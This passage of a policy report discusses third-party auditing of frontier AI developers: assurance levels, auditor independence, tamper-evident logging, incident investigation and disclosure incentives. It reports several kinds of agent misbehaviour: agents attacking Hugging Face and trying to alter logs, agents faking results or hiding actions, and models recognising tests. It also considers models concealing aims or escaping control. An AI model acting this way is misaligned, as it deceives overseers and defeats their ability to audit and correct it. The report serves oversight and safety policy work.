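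### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for routine outside checks. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. Some of the contributors worked for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would gain work from the plan.

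Auditors would state how much confidence their conclusions deserve by using one of four levels:

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, unredacted safety arguments and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
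| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the Phoenix hospital, a level 1 auditor would have read the director's waiting-time figures and interviewed her about them. A level 2 auditor would have recalculated a sample from the records. Only a level 3 auditor could have searched any drawer in the building.

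Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they considered the two higher levels not yet achievable, but thought they might become possible in 2027 if investment began soon. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research used interviews and internal data, as a level 2 audit does, but it covered only one question, so it could not support similar confidence in the company as a whole.

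Under this plan, officials could not yet get an audit that rules out deliberate deception. Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, and level 2 audits can also catch cherry-picked test results. They would still be valuable, because much of the misleading reassurance in the historical cases involved true but selective statements or sincere optimism.

A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's main duties. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time for the specialised groups that evaluate frontier AI safety. METR raised about $71 million in six months but was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI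 systems?*.

Auditors also need something definite to check, but companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify, and nobody has agreed on detailed criteria for passing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a federal proposal, warned that the necessary evaluation methods, measures for loss of control and certified assessors did not yet exist. It feared that Congress might override state AI laws before a replacement was ready.

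### Models that change faster than reviewers can report

Anthropic's August risk report described its models as of July 15, 2026. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20, 97 days after that date. By then METR had released its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A public inquiry would be even slower. The first volume of the Post Office inquiry's report appeared almost five years after ministers set up the inquiry.

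A slow investigation can still be useful if it studies things that change slowly. A developer may release several models without changing who decides on releases, how warnings reach those people or what pressures they face. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing these once or twice a year, examining each release or serious incident when it happens, and monitoring day-to-day behaviour automatically. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on, such as a particular model and set of filters, and would lapse when one of them changed. A legislator could then see that an assurance had expired, which an ordinary report does not show.

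### Who chooses the auditor, and surprise tests

Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. It will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that such firms should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The Gujarat experiment supports their concern, because auditors there reported far more honestly when factories neither chose nor paid them and engineers repeated their readings.

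Companies can still pay for audits if somebody else controls the money. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with $10 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year, about the price of a level 3 audit, and a public body could use it to hire and assign the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list such funds and payment by insurers among several options, but do not choose one because there is so little evidence about how well they work. Random assignment would also be hard because only a handful of groups are qualified, and most of their staff know people at the companies.

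Under laws signed in September 2026, California will require independent AI auditors to register with the state. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject being audited. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that the laws do not require any developer to have an audit. Compulsory registration starts in 2029, though the governor has ordered officials to carry out parts of the laws about a year early.

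Surprise repeat tests would keep a developer from preparing. The auditor could keep the questions secret, forbid the developer to train on them, and check that customers use the same model the developer submitted. The model itself could still recognise a test, as Volkswagen's software did. To check for that, the auditor needs evidence from real work, such as records of what agents did outside tests, or copies of real tasks with one detail changed.

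### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Investigators can rerun an AI incident, which the Rogers Commission could not do with Challenger. Anthropic did this when it changed the evidence available to its models and checked whether they still attacked. An outsider could do the same, but only if the company has kept the model, the instructions and a full record of what happened.

Those records need protection from the agents as well as the staff, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to alter logs. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. One way to protect the records is to include in each log entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, and to deposit the latest code regularly with an outsider. If anyone later alters an old entry, the codes after it will no longer match the deposited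 one.

Even a perfect log cannot reveal work that nobody logged. Auditors can look for unlogged work by comparing the log with the company's total computing. If the chips did 100 units of work and the logged jobs explain 92, the other eight need explaining. Brundage and colleagues call this accounting technically challenging, and at the lower levels auditors would probably have to trust the company's figures.

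### A standing accident investigator

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is separate from the FAA, employs its own experts and can compel evidence. Arnold and Llerena proposed a similar federal body for AI, which could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in groups such as METR. According to Common Dreams, they wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

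In July 2026, METR set out what such an investigation should cover. It would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether a particular round of training had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would remove that cause. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

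A permanent body could start investigating immediately, whereas the Post Office inquiry spent its first eight months without the power to compel anyone to give evidence. But an investigator can act only on incidents it hears about, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The body would therefore need broader reporting rules than California's, which did not require the attack to be reported.

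### When there may be no inquiry afterwards

Investigators could study Challenger, Grenfell Tower and the 737 MAX because the courts, the files and the government survived each disaster. The worst outcomes that AI developers assess might destroy all three. If a model escaped human control on a large scale, there might be nobody able to hold an inquiry, so a method that works only after a catastrophe would be no use.

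Smaller incidents offer a chance to learn before a major accident. METR's review of four developers in early 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which the agents faked results or hid what they had done. These cases could be warnings like the O-ring erosion found on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

The comparison holds only if smaller incidents of the same kind would come before a catastrophe. An agent that pursues its task recklessly will probably cause many minor incidents first. A model that hid its aims until it could succeed might cause none, and a clean record would then be weak evidence of safety. Governments would have to judge that danger in advance, using assessments whose detection rate is unknown.

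*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build AI evaluators with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months, and the estimates could trigger regulation. The evaluators could read far more than six visiting researchers can. However, nobody could check their accuracy on disasters that have never happened, and because they would run on frontier models, they might share the faults they are meant to detect.

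### Would disclosure stop developers from looking?

METR's main request is for companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, made this request to senators in September 2026. METR also wants companies to record incidents of misbehavior systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

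The METR employee who described the questionnaire would ideally let outsiders see almost everything that a company's own researchers can, so nobody would have to guess in advance which facts would matter. But the employee conceded that this would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China, and expected a more limited system built on outside audits.

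Arnold and Llerena's warning that reporting duties can discourage testing applies to the limited version too. If a developer thinks a new test has a 20% chance of revealing a serious problem, and disclosing that problem would delay a product at a cost of $50 million, running the test has an expected cost of $10 million. Skipping it costs nothing until something goes wrong. Even if skipping the test were illegal, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to change the developer's decision. A developer that feared an expensive accident would have its own reason to run the test, but that reason is weakest for harms that fall mainly on other people.

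The problem comes mostly from rules that require a company to report only what it happens to find. If the law instead required every developer to run a particular test and publish the result either way, developers could no longer avoid bad news by not testing. This would also remove the difficulty Dye identified, that a company might be silent because it honestly doesn't know. A reader who knew that the company had run the test could treat a missing result as a bad one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a similar conclusion when a company refuses them access without good reason.

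Developers given a fixed list of tests may train their models to pass it and stop looking for other problems. Outside auditors who can choose their own tests reduce that risk. California's new laws also give developers a reason to look for problems, since an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm. But this would make a lenient auditor especially valuable to a company with something to hide, so it is more important that someone else choose the auditor.
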